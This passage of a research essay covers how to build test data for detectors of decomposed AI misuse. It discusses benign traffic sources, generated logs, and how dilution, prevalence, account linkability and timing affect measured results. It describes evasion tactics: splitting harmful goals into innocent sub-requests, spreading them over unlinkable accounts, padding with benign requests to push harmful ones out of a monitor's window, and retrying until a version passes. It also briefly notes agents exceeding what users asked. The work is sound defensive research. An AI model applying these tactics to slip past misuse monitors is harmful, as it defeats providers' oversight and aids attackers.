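The harm window has the same problem, because its labelling instructions count unauthorised access as harm and the rater has to infer permission from the transcript. If one person had permission and another didn't, but their transcripts were identical, a consistent rater would give both the same label and be wrong about one of them.

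Builders can still include some pairs of files with identical text and opposite labels, provided they report the results for those pairs separately. If 20 of 100 attackers each have a benign user with identical text, a detector that reads only the text can't get above 80% recall without flagging some of those benign users. A detector that does must be using some other difference between the files, such as an account number or a timestamp.

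## Finding or making the benign traffic

Benign data serves two purposes in testing a misuse detector. A representative sample of ordinary traffic is used to estimate how many ordinary users the detector would flag. Benign look-alikes show whether the detector can tell an attack from similar honest work.

### Why a test needs both kinds

Suppose a service has a million honest users, and 1,000 of them are careers advisers who write cover letters for many different people. Suppose also that a detector for the job-application scheme flags 60% of the advisers and 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 600 advisers and 500 others, or 0.11% of honest users.

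If a builder tests this detector on 5,000 random users, the sample will contain about five advisers, and the detector will flag five or six people in total. The resulting estimate of roughly 0.1% is correct, but it hides the fact that most careers advisers get flagged. A test on advisers alone would reveal this. But its false-positive rate of 60% is more than 500 times the rate among all honest users, so it would make the detector look useless. In general,

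$$f = \lambda f_{\text{alike}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{other}},$$

where $f$ is the false-positive rate among all honest users, $\lambda$ is the share of them whose work resembles an attack, and the other two terms are the rates inside and outside that group. Representative traffic measures $f$ and look-alikes measure $f_{\text{alike}}$. Constructed look-alikes can't reveal $\lambda$, because the builder decides how many to make.

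*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* reports false alarms on plain and hard benign data separately. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 14 plain scenarios, in which people ask an agent for ordinary work within its role. The 14 hard scenarios apply two patterns to each of seven roles. In one pattern, a long series of harmless approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In the other, agents working in parallel each get half of an instruction, so their work looks coordinated only to someone who reads both halves. The agent's policy allows the final request in every hard scenario, so any alarm there is a false one.

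The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 14, in which three detectors raised a false alarm. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the detector reads | Plain | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 3 | 9 |
| The whole log at once | 0 | 7 |
| Up to 50 messages, chosen mainly for being unusual | 0 | 3 |

The detector that reads the whole log would have looked perfect if tested only on the plain scenarios. The difference between its 0 and 7 false alarms is probably not due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 3 in the last column could be. Zero alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The plain scenarios also aren't a representative sample, since they come from a pool of seed tasks, and the paper warns against using its scores to estimate rates on real traffic.

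The benchmark's code contains four more look-alike patterns, but its author dropped them after an audit found that they led the model to write sessions that broke the agent's policy. Anyone who builds look-alikes runs this risk, because the more closely an innocent trace resembles an attack, the easier it is to produce a real attack with a benign label.

Two patterns are also few for 26 types of attack. The second version of CSTM-Bench kept the same benign scenarios, so none of them matches the cover stories in the reworded attacks. A detector that treated every claim of authorisation as suspect might catch more of these attacks, and the test would hardly measure its false alarms on honest testers.

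### Public chat logs

Representative traffic has to come from real users, and the easiest source is published chat logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes a million conversations that 210,479 people had with 25 models on a public website between April and August 2023. People averaged fewer than five conversations each, and conversations averaged two turns. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the operators to publish what they wrote. The operators left unsafe conversations in the dataset for others to study, so a builder can't assume that every user was innocent. The user count also doesn't show which conversations belong to the same person.

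*WildChat* (2024) comes closer. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and asked users for consent in two steps. They published each conversation with a hash of the user's IP address, which hides the address but is the same each time that address appears. They didn't link each user's conversations, but they note that researchers could do so with the hashes and the published browser details. *WildVis* (2024) presents a search tool in which clicking on a hash shows only the conversations from that address.

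Most of the resulting histories are very short. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a larger edition of WildChat to study how people's use of chatbots changes over time. After cleaning, it had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, covering March 2023 to July 2025. There are about 692,000 more conversations than addresses, so at least 62% of the addresses have just one conversation. Most of the million conversations in the original WildChat have a single turn, according to *WildFeedback* (2024).

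A stateful detector will produce few false positives on such data because most users have little history. In the earlier example, a detector that flags anyone with two of four capabilities would flag about 86% of honest users with 50 sessions, but only 0.2% of those with one. A false-positive rate measured on WildChat would mostly reflect users with one session, so it would understate the rate for users with long histories. Reporting the rate separately for short and long histories would avoid this problem.

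The longest histories are also the least reliable. To remove shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped every address with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but about 677,000 conversations, or 21%. Some of these addresses probably belonged to universities or offices, and others to individuals who used the service heavily. The filter makes sense for a study of typical users, but in a test of a misuse detector it removes the honest people with the most history, whom a detector that accumulates evidence is most likely to flag.

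Keeping the shared addresses, on the other hand, can make many people look like one user. If 50 students write job applications from one university address, the log seems to show a single user applying under 50 names, much like the fraudster in the job scheme. The WildChat paper also reports that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, which would break one person's history into several short ones.

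*PromptPrint* (2026), which tries to recognise people by how they write prompts, treats these mistakes as noise that makes its results conservative. The same argument doesn't work for false alarms, because merging several people's histories would tend to raise a stateful detector's false-positive rate and splitting one person's history would tend to lower it. A builder therefore can't tell whether the mistakes raise or lower the measured rate overall.

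The people in these logs may also be unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat needed no account and had looser usage limits than a regular ChatGPT account. It cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chats. People who agree to publication may also keep their more sensitive work elsewhere. Both logs record conversations with chatbots, while many of the attackers that Anthropic and Cisco Talos described used agents that run commands. The logs therefore lack honest agent users, whose tool calls a detector for those attacks would have to judge.

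### What the users agreed to

WildChat's users agreed twice to the publication of their chats, but they may not have thought about what a long record would reveal. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in the dataset, even though WildChat's creators had used automated tools to remove names and similar details. Cross-session tests increase the privacy risk because they require linking a user's conversations, and several harmless details can together identify someone.

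*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a better arrangement for this purpose. Volunteers install an extension that donates their conversations with open models. It records the time and an anonymous user ID but no IP address, so it can link one person's conversations even if their address changes. Donors can withhold any conversation, which leaves gaps in the histories, and the missing conversations are probably more sensitive than the rest.

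AI companies have much better records, but outsiders rarely get them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also analysed Bing Copilot logs, which it says cannot be made public. It used WildChat so that others could check its findings.

### Splitting innocent goals

Sun and colleagues built their dataset without user histories because their detector, TwinGate, is for a service that can't tell who sent any request. The dataset includes 603,842 independent benign queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M and four instruction datasets (CodeAlpaca, Dolly, UltraChat and WizardLM). Instruction datasets are collections of tasks and answers for training models. They raise fewer privacy problems than chat logs, since people or models wrote most of the tasks for that purpose, but they don't show how often real users ask for something or what the same person asks next.

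The more unusual part of the dataset is the 250,625 benign goals that Sun and colleagues split into smaller questions, using the same three models that split the 8,681 harmful goals. The questions from both sets of goals, nearly all of them innocent, make up about five sixths of the dataset's requests.

Without these benign goals, only the attackers would send groups of related questions. A detector could then score well by flagging any group of requests that seem to belong to one project. In real use, it would flag everyone with a project, including an honest applicant who asks for a résumé on Monday and interview practice on Friday. Using the same models to split both kinds of goal also means that any pattern a model produces, such as starting every question in the same way, appears in innocent requests as well as in attacks.

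The split benign goals match the attacks in structure but probably not in topic, because they come from general task collections (Stanford Alpaca, AlpacaEval and Magpie) rather than safety benchmarks. For the arsonist who asks about electrical faults, the ideal benign match is an electrician or fire investigator who asks similar questions. Nobody selected for requests from such people, though a general collection may contain a few by chance.

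The safety filter makes honest requests that look suspicious even rarer. Sun and colleagues removed every query and goal that the source datasets marked as possibly unsafe, then everything that the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged. This is a reasonable way to remove openly harmful requests, but it can't remove decomposed attacks from LMSYS-Chat-1M, because their parts look harmless one at a time.

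Suppose 1% of honest requests look suspicious, and a detector flags 10% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Its false-positive rate is about 0.2%. If a filter first removes the suspicious-looking requests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, although the detector is the same. Llama Guard benefits most from the filtering. Sun and colleagues compare TwinGate with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is apparently also the model they used as the filter. If so, it had already passed all the independent benign queries, so its false-positive rate on those would be close to zero regardless of its real quality.

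Sun and colleagues also removed duplicate requests from their test set. TwinGate flags a request if its apparent purpose is too similar to that of an earlier one, so it could flag a harmless question just because somebody repeated it. To prevent this, another part of the system looks for near-identical earlier requests and reuses the decision it made then. Sun and colleagues say that real traffic is full of repeats, which would cause an unacceptable number of false alarms without this safeguard. Because the test set has no repeats, TwinGate's reported false-positive rate, below 0.2%, doesn't show how well the safeguard works.

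### Writing logs instead of running the work

For agents, the benign data has to include tool calls and their results as well as requests. *FragBench* ran its attacks in a sandbox but rejected the option of running innocent projects through the same system, because of the cost and the work of setting up realistic environments. Instead, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write fictional logs of innocent work in the same format as the attack logs.

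Their first attempt consisted of independent single sessions. These were easy to generate but "almost trivially separable" from the attacks, which all run over several sessions. A program that counted sessions would have had a perfect score. The builders then matched the benign data to the attacks more closely:

- Benign projects now run over several sessions, mostly eight, which is the median for the attacks. A bug produced too many with exactly eight, and the others have 7 to 14. The shortest and longest attacks therefore have no benign counterparts of the same length.
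- The model got descriptions of the attackers' tools, along with typical sizes for what those tools receive and return. Most file reads return 200 to 1,500 bytes, but a few per project return 5,000 to 15,000. Early versions had only short files.
- Each project uses one of the six wordings that the builders used to disguise the attacks, so a request that sounds like a system administrator's isn't a sign of an attacker.
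- About 30% of the sessions contain errors such as a missing file, after which the agent recovers.

The builders generated all the sessions of a project in a single model call so that a file from one session would have the same contents in the next. The longest projects exceeded the model's output limit, so the builders had to generate them in two parts.

This is a careful list, and other builders could easily forget to match the sizes of tool results. But the tool results in every *FragBench* attack log come from tools that ran, and a model made up the results in every benign log. A real search returns whatever is in the folder, including irrelevant files, while an invented one tends to return results that fit the scenario. The builders acknowledge that they matched only the differences they had anticipated, and that the two halves may differ in some way they didn't measure. Such differences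 could partly explain their detectors' high scores.

Running even a few hundred of the innocent projects in the sandbox would have been worthwhile. It would have taken far fewer resources than running them all, and the builders could have checked whether their detectors treated real and imagined benign logs alike.

Generated logs solve the problems of consent and identity. *FragBench* gives every event a user and a session without risking any real person's privacy. But its builders also had to choose what the honest users do, and they picked mostly office and technical work, such as IT support, compliance audits and course preparation. Their listed themes don't include authorised security testing, which may be the hardest innocent work to distinguish from an attack.

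### What one company's false alarms looked like

Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, has published some evidence on what real benign look-alikes are. It ran a detector of dangerous agent activity on a fixed set of its internal records and reviewed 610 of the flagged sessions. The reviewers looked at the original request, what the agent did, whether the person had permission, and the result.

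| Outcome of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Possible | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed, and the figure would be 8% even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real. Most of the false alarms came from work that involves the same steps as an attack, such as reviewing a system's security, checking permissions, and troubleshooting servers. Snowflake also found that the detecting model's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were innocent.

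This is a vendor's own account of a product under development, and no outsider has the sessions. The detector selected the set, so the 561 innocent sessions are a sample of what this detector wrongly flagged, and another detector might wrongly flag different work. Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector didn't flag, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate. Snowflake also says the results don't measure accuracy in production. The 21 confirmed cases include agents that went beyond what an honest user had asked for, so they aren't all misuse by people.

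Still, the list of false alarms is useful because it differs from what dataset builders have imagined. The hard scenarios in CSTM-Bench copy the shape of an attack, such as a run of approvals with one more at the end. Snowflake's employees, by contrast, had legitimate reasons for doing things that attackers also do. *FragBench* covers some of this work, including system administration and IT support, but not the security reviews. A builder without access to company logs could at least write look-alikes for each kind of work on Snowflake's list.

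A company that tests on its own records knows which employee ran each session, and often whether they had permission, but its detector may not be able to use this information. Snowflake removes identifying details before the model reads a session and replaces them with aliases that hold only within that session. This protects employees but also stops the model from recognising the same person in two sessions. Snowflake's findings therefore cover benign work that looks like an attack within a single session, and don't show how often an honest employee's work over a month resembles a decomposed attack.

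To find that out, a company would need to keep aliases the same for the whole period and review some randomly chosen employees as well as the flagged ones. The random sample would give an estimate of $f$, and the reviewed false alarms could serve as look-alikes. Collecting these from several detectors would be better, because look-alikes drawn only from one detector's false alarms would make that detector seem worse than its competitors.

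## Combining attacks and benign traffic into one stream

Once a builder has attack traces and benign traces, four decisions remain about how to combine them. For the job-application scheme, they are:

- how many innocent requests the fraudster sends between the cover letters (dilution);
- how many honest users there are for each fraudster (prevalence);
- whether the service can tell that the fraudster's accounts belong together (linkability);
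- how many minutes or weeks pass between requests (timing).

Papers often describe the mix with a single ratio of harmful to benign, which can mean either dilution or prevalence. In BSD, the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, the ratio measures dilution, so 1 in 100 means that 1% of an attacker's own requests are harmful. In the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, it measures prevalence, so 1 to 100 means one harmful conversation for every 100 benign ones from other sources.

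Two logs with the same share of harmful requests can pose different problems for a detector, depending on how those requests are spread across accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 requests in a log are harmful. They could come from 10 attackers who each send 100 harmful requests and nothing else, or from 1,000 attackers who each hide one harmful request among 99 innocent ones. A detector that reads whole accounts has 100 pieces of evidence against each attacker in the first log but only one in the second.

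### Dilution within an attacker's history

The effect of dilution depends on how the detector combines requests. Suppose that suspicion scores follow bell curves and that harmful requests score one standard deviation higher on average than innocent ones. A detector that judges single requests then has an AUC of 0.76. If it instead compares the total score of ten harmful requests with the total for an honest user's ten requests, the AUC is about 0.99. If the attacker adds 90 innocent requests, and the honest user also has 100 requests, the AUC falls back to 0.76. With 390 innocent requests added, and 400 requests from the honest user, it is 0.64.

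An attacker can also evade a detector that reads only the latest requests by sending enough innocent ones to push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues found that this kind of detector worked when about half of the attacker's requests were harmful but failed when the attacker spaced the harmful ones out.

Their alternative detector keeps a user's 30 most suspicious requests instead of the latest 30. They tested it on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The attackers among these users mix sub-requests from BSD's refused questions with harmless requests. They chose the limit of 30 by assuming that the model can read about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once and that each request takes up about 1,000.

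The Llama Guard model trained on such attacks had an AUC of 0.76 on single requests and 0.79 when it both picked the 30 requests and judged them together. That gain is surprisingly small for a detector that can read up to 30 requests instead of one, and much smaller than Llama-3-70B's, from 0.71 to 0.86. The two AUCs in each pair aren't quite comparable, since the first measures how well the model ranks requests and the second how well it ranks users. Dilution probably explains part of the small gain, and Llama Guard, the smaller model, may also be bad at combining weak evidence.

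Keeping the most suspicious requests helps only if harmful requests tend to score higher than innocent ones. With the bell curves described earlier, about 3 of an attacker's 10 harmful requests would be among the 30 highest-scoring requests in a history of 400, while the latest 30 would contain fewer than one on average. But the other 27 or so high-scoring requests would be innocent ones that happen to look suspicious.

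Honest users with long histories have the same problem. The 30 highest scores among 400 innocent requests would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for innocent requests, which is higher than the score of a typical harmful request. A test therefore needs honest users with histories as long as the attackers'.

BSD's appendix reports precision at increasing levels of dilution. The table gives percentages, with recall held at 90%.

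| Harmful share of requests | Judging single requests | Reading the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4 | 18.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

The values in the middle column fall mostly because there were more harmless requests for the detector to flag, not because it got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The first three values are what one would expect from a detector that always flags 90% of harmful requests and between 54% and 60% of harmless ones.

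The last column looks much better because it hardly changes, but it appears to count users instead of requests. If so, its precision depends on the share of attackers among the simulated users, which the paper doesn't give. The last row is also odd. If one request in 4,000 is harmful and histories have at most 400 requests, at least 90% of the attackers would have no harmful request at all, and there would be nothing to detect. The test may have used longer histories. (The appendix also lists a "false positive rate" of 81% to 87% for this detector, but this is one minus the precision, so it doesn't mean that the detector flags most honest users.)

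Pramod and colleagues give each gap between sub-requests a 50% chance of receiving a benign request, which dilutes attacks much less. An attack with seven sub-requests, the median, has six gaps and gets three benign requests on average, so about 30% of the trace is benign. The benign share can never reach half. An attack with three sub-requests has only two gaps, and a quarter of such attacks would get no benign requests. The trace also stays in one conversation, so this method tests whether benign requests distract a monitor but not whether they push the harmful ones out of its memory.

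### Prevalence among users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 9 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, finding the nine attackers takes more than 800 hours.

In a balanced test with 100 attackers and 100 honest users, the same detector flags 90 attackers and one honest user, so its precision is 98.9%. In general,

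$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attackers, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to the same detector.

| Attackers among accounts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 101 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

A builder can calculate these figures without a million accounts if the detector judges each account separately. Its recall and false-positive rate then don't depend on the mix of attackers and honest users. The builder can measure recall on a set of attackers and the false-positive rate on a separate set of honest users, then calculate precision for any prevalence.

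A low enough false-positive rate is hard to measure. In the example, for half of the flags to be right, the detector could flag at most 9 of the 999,990 honest users, or about 0.0009%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a builder would need to test the detector on roughly 330,000 honest accounts with no false alarms. WildChat has enough addresses for this, but most have only one conversation.

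Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real prevalence, so builders have to assume one. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, assumes that at most a few percent of a provider's accounts and between 0.01% and 5% of its transactions are adversarial. Lee starts from one company's estimate that bots made up 73% of open-web traffic in 2023 and another's of about 37% for 2024, and argues that payment and identity checks filter out most of this traffic. That argument is plausible but doesn't imply a particular number. The range is also too wide to be of much use, because the example detector's precision would be 0.9% at $\pi$ = 0.01% and 83% at $\pi$ = 5%.

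### When more traffic changes what a detector catches

Calculating precision afterwards doesn't work for a detector that compares accounts with each other. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups similar sessions from all users, so more innocent traffic puts more innocent sessions in each group. These can trigger reviews by themselves, and they can also crowd out the attacker's sessions, because the reviewing model reads only the most suspicious ones. The amount of traffic can therefore change recall as well as precision.

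To test this, the researchers inserted the conversations from an attack at random positions in a stream of benign ones, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. In the paper's example, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of benign traffic.

The paper calls the combined stream "simulated datacenter traffic", but its benign conversations come from research collections. These include agent runs on programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and recorded conversations about navigating websites. None of the collections focuses on security work, so the stream probably has few of the honest users whose work most resembles the attacks.

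The table compares the cross-account monitor with a standard one that reads each conversation separately. Both use the same small model, gpt-4.1-mini.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
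| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better with both amounts of traffic, but catching about 85% of the attacks meant refusing 4.30% of benign conversations in the larger stream, compared with roughly 3% or less in the smaller one. These figures don't clearly support the paper's statement that the monitor's advantage narrows as traffic grows, because the gap is 6 to 12 points in the smaller stream and 11 in the larger, at different false-positive rates.

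Real services probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. At 100 to 1, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a wrongful refusal rate of 4.30% means about 1,170 wrongful refusals. At 10,000 to 1, the same rate would give about 117,000 for the same 272 harmful conversations, and recall might fall further.

The paper also reports that the cross-account monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one, measured by the number of harmful steps the attacker completes before detection. A missed attack counts at its full length. Near the slow end of the distribution, the number was 25.4 for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. But the cross-account monitor also caught more of the attacks in that comparison (85.0% versus 68.3%), so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. The figures don't show how much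 earlier it caught the attacks that both monitors detected.

### Accounts that the service cannot connect

The cross-account monitor relies on similarities between an attacker's sessions. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) ask what a detector can do if nothing in the traffic shows which accounts belong together. They distinguish the accounts a service can link from the people who share the answers. If a fraudster uses six unconnected accounts, the service records six users, but one person gets all the cover letters.

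The benchmark has 91 harmful programming tasks that commercial models refuse. Completing them requires 365 pieces of functionality, each of which a model supplies when asked for it separately. The researchers also made 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces and used automatic tests to check that the answers provide the requested functionality. A further 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat, serve as background.

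They then keep the text, order and accounts fixed and change only which of the matching requests belongs to the attacker. A detector therefore can't identify the attacker from the wording, just as it can't tell an authorised tester from an intruder who types the same thing.

The researchers calculate the best result that any detector could achieve here. Their ideal defender knows the full history, every link between accounts that the service can make, and exactly which piece of functionality each request provides. It has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't know who shares answers with whom. If the attacker's requests are otherwise indistinguishable from benign ones and nobody tries again after a refusal, the lowest possible success rate for attacks is

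$$A_1 = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

$B$ is the average number of matching benign requests that the defender blocks. Each task has a piece that the fewest honest users ask for, and $D$ is the sum of these user counts over all tasks.

For example, suppose there are ten tasks, and 20 honest users ask for the least requested piece of each. To be sure of stopping one task, the defender has to block all 21 people who ask for that piece, 20 of whom are honest. Stopping all ten tasks means wrongly refusing 200 requests, so $D = 200$. A defender that accepts only 100 wrongful refusals can stop half of the attacks. In the benchmark, $D$ is 1,998, or 17.5% of the matching benign requests. If the defender may block only 1% of those requests, attacks succeed about 94% of the time.

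That result applies if every honest project comes from a new account, as the attacker's requests do. If honest users who need a certain piece instead keep returning with the same recognisable accounts, the defender can block new accounts and stop every attack while refusing 0.8% of the matching benign requests. The two cases differ only in how the requests are assigned to accounts. A dataset builder who assigns honest requests carelessly could therefore make the problem look almost solved or almost hopeless.

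### Why retries favour the attacker

Now suppose that users can try again after a refusal, up to a total of $R$ attempts. To stop an attacker, the defender has to block every attempt. Honest users whose requests look the same also try again, and the defender has to block them each time too. If it may refuse only a fixed share of requests, it can stop fewer people for good as $R$ increases. The formula becomes

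$$A_R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of matching benign requests that the defender blocks, and $d$ is the share it would have to block to stop every attack if nobody retried. The table gives the ideal defender's results for $\beta = 1\%$. The first row and the middle value of the second follow from the formula, and the paper reports the others.

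| How honest requests are spread over accounts | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new account for every project | 94% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Random grouping (median) | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Stable, recognisable accounts | 0% | 37% | 92% |

This result depends on whether the limit applies to refused requests or failed projects. Under random grouping with 16 attempts, refusing 1% of requests makes only 0.063% of honest projects fail permanently, because each failed project uses up 16 refusals. If the limit applied to failed projects, the formula would be $1 - f/d$, where $f$ is the share of honest projects that fail, and retries would make no difference to the ideal defender. Sun and colleagues give both versions. A service might reasonably care more about failed projects, though 16 refusals in a row are also worse for a customer than one.

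Retries also let an attacker learn which versions of a request get through. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will pass. A defender can prevent this by blocking every version of the request, but then honest users can't get an answer to that request either.

The tested detectors did worse than the ideal defender. They were allowed to block at most 1% of the matching benign requests and 0.5% of the background traffic. On eleven groups of tasks not used to build or tune them, every detector that kept to these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. One detector had a perfect list of what each request provides. With a single record for the whole service, it could stop every attack only by refusing over 22% of the matching benign requests, but when it kept a separate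 record for each linked group of accounts, an attacker with new accounts got past it every time.

These experiments are good evidence that understanding individual requests better can't replace knowing who is behind them. They are weaker evidence about how existing products would perform, because the researchers had to adapt other people's detectors, and several of the language models judging requests read only the first 400 characters. The tasks are also synthetic, and the paper describes its groupings of accounts as test conditions and doesn't claim that real users behave that way.

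### Detecting attacks without any identities

TwinGate, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers, uses no account information and relies on similarity to earlier requests. Its test data is one long stream in which any number of other people's requests can come between two parts of an attack. Sun and colleagues report that TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

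They also tried requiring more than one similar earlier request before blocking. On a smaller test, requiring one gave 77% recall, and the first block came at the attacker's 2.65th request on average. Requiring three reduced recall to 51% and delayed the average first block to request 4.11. Waiting for more evidence gives the attacker more answers, and some attacks end before there is enough evidence to block them.

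In the unlinkable-identities benchmark, an adapted version of TwinGate stopped no attacks while staying within the limits on wrongful refusals. The adaptation may be part of the reason, but the two datasets also differ in what counts as a mistake. In TwinGate's data, any request that comes from a harmful goal is an attack, and few honest users ask for exactly the same thing. In the unlinkable-identities benchmark, each piece of an attack has at least ten matching benign requests.

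Which is more realistic depends on the attacker's goal. Thousands of honest people ask for cover letters, so the job scheme resembles the newer benchmark. For an unusual piece of code with few legitimate uses, TwinGate's data may be more realistic. A builder could estimate this for each goal by searching public chat logs for requests whose answers would provide the same thing.

Real attackers may also leave more connections between accounts than in the worst case. For two months, six testers tried to get past the 2026 cross-account monitor, using 1,159 user IDs and 2,985 sessions. Brown and colleagues found that the testers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs, and that the monitor flagged more requests as related activity built up across sessions. This is some of the best evidence that content alone can link accounts. But the testers were trying many attacks on a research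 system, and someone with one goal and a reason to be careful might reuse attacks less.

### Timing

Most of these streams give the order of requests but not their times. BSD draws a user's earlier requests at random, the 2026 streams place harmful conversations at random positions, and TwinGate's threat model numbers requests in order of arrival. Order alone doesn't show how long a detector needs to keep requests. A user's latest 30 requests cover ten days for someone who sends three a day, but only about half an hour for an agent that sends one a minute. In the job scheme, weeks may pass between the cover letter and the interview.

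Random placement also spreads an attack evenly over the stream. An attacker who runs several agents at once would instead produce a burst, which should be easier to spot. Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 campaign, which Lee quotes, describes thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". A patient attacker would space requests further apart, so detection would depend on whether the monitor still has the old evidence in memory. Keeping everything would not fully solve this, because Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous entries caused many false alarms when they stayed in their monitor's memory too long.

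Lee's dataset, from September 2026, simulates behaviour over time in more detail. It consists of sessions on an imaginary AI service, and the simulator generates each measurement from three things:

- other measurements in the same session, so that more requests mean more tokens;
- the same user's earlier sessions;
- the state of any campaign the account belongs to, so that accounts in a bot farm are active at similar times and may share devices.

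If a dataset builder drew each measurement independently, an account's earlier activity would not affect its later activity, and the accounts in a bot farm would appear unrelated. Modeling these dependencies would also work for decomposed attacks. For example, a simulated fraudster could wait for an employer's reply before asking for interview answers, and two contractors could work the same shifts.

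Lee's dataset doesn't test for decomposed attacks. The detector assigns each session to one of eight types of abuse, such as jailbreaks and stolen credentials, or to none. Lee leaves out campaigns that combine several types, because detecting them requires evidence from several accounts. Some of the timing assumptions are also doubtful for agents. Lee expects the gaps between requests to vary little for bots and a lot for people, but an honest developer's coding agent also works at a machine's pace.

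The dataset shows how much the labels matter. Lee measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.02, since 98% of the data is benign. The same detector scored 0.993 against the simulator's true labels but 0.313 against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a company's safety team would have. A company that tests on its own records could badly underestimate a good detector.

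### Which settings rest on evidence

The table compares the settings in these datasets with the closest published observations of real attackers.

| Setting | Values in the datasets | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | from about 30% innocent requests to all but 1 in 4,000 | eight of a drone team's nine accounts did ordinary work |
| Prevalence | 1 harmful conversation per 10 or 100 benign ones; 2% of Lee's data | numbers of banned accounts, without the number of honest ones |
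| Linkability | one account per attacker, no identities, or groupings set by rule | 9, 16 and 29 accounts in three of Anthropic's cases |
| Timing | random order, or simulated sessions | campaigns lasting weeks; several requests per second in one |

Linkability has the most evidence, but the counts of accounts per attacker are probably too low. A company can count only the accounts it has connected, so an attacker with 9 known accounts may have had 20. Attackers whose accounts nobody connected don't appear as groups.

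Prevalence would be hard to measure even for an AI company. If 10 accounts in a million belong to attackers, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 randomly chosen accounts to find one, and they might not recognise it. A company could at least assess dilution and timing in cases it has already confirmed, by counting the innocent requests and measuring the gaps between sub-requests. Publishing those figures would reveal little about any individual user.

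Until then, testing a range of values makes more sense than defending a single one. Three values for each of the four settings give 81 streams, and a program can assemble all of them from the same traces. If the builder releases the traces and the program instead of one finished stream, other researchers can rerun the test when somebody publishes better numbers.

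## When a detector learns how the data was made

A shortcut is a difference between attack and benign data that comes from how the data was made and lets a detector score well without recognising attacks. Suppose the fraudsters' requests in the job-application scheme come from a program that ends every sentence with a full stop, while the honest applicants' requests come from a chat log in which many people leave out the full stop. A detector trained on this data could separate the two groups by checking the last character of each request. It would score well on this dataset but be useless against real fraudsters, because they punctuate the same way honest applicants do.

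| How the builder made the data | What a detector could learn |
|---|---|
| Different models or people produced the attack and benign traces | the habits of each producer |
| Attack and benign traces differ in length or format | to count sessions, messages or bytes |
| Real tools ran for one class only | what real tool output looks like |
| Variants of one seed appear in both the training and the test data | the particular plan behind each campaign |

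Shared seeds differ slightly from the rest because a detector that has memorised a plan does recognise that attack. However, its score doesn't show whether it would recognise a new one.

Shortcuts mostly help detectors that train on the dataset, because they can learn which differences predict the labels. A general language model that is only asked whether a trace looks suspicious has no basis for using a difference in full stops. It can still benefit from a difference that looks suspicious in itself. For example, if the model that invents the tool results is given the attacker's goal, it might make them more incriminating than real ones.

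### Older lessons from intrusion detection

Security researchers have run into this problem before. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated network traffic with attacks hidden in it so that DARPA, the American defence research agency, could test systems that detect break-ins. In his 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, John McHugh objected, among other things, that the laboratory had given no evidence that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms.

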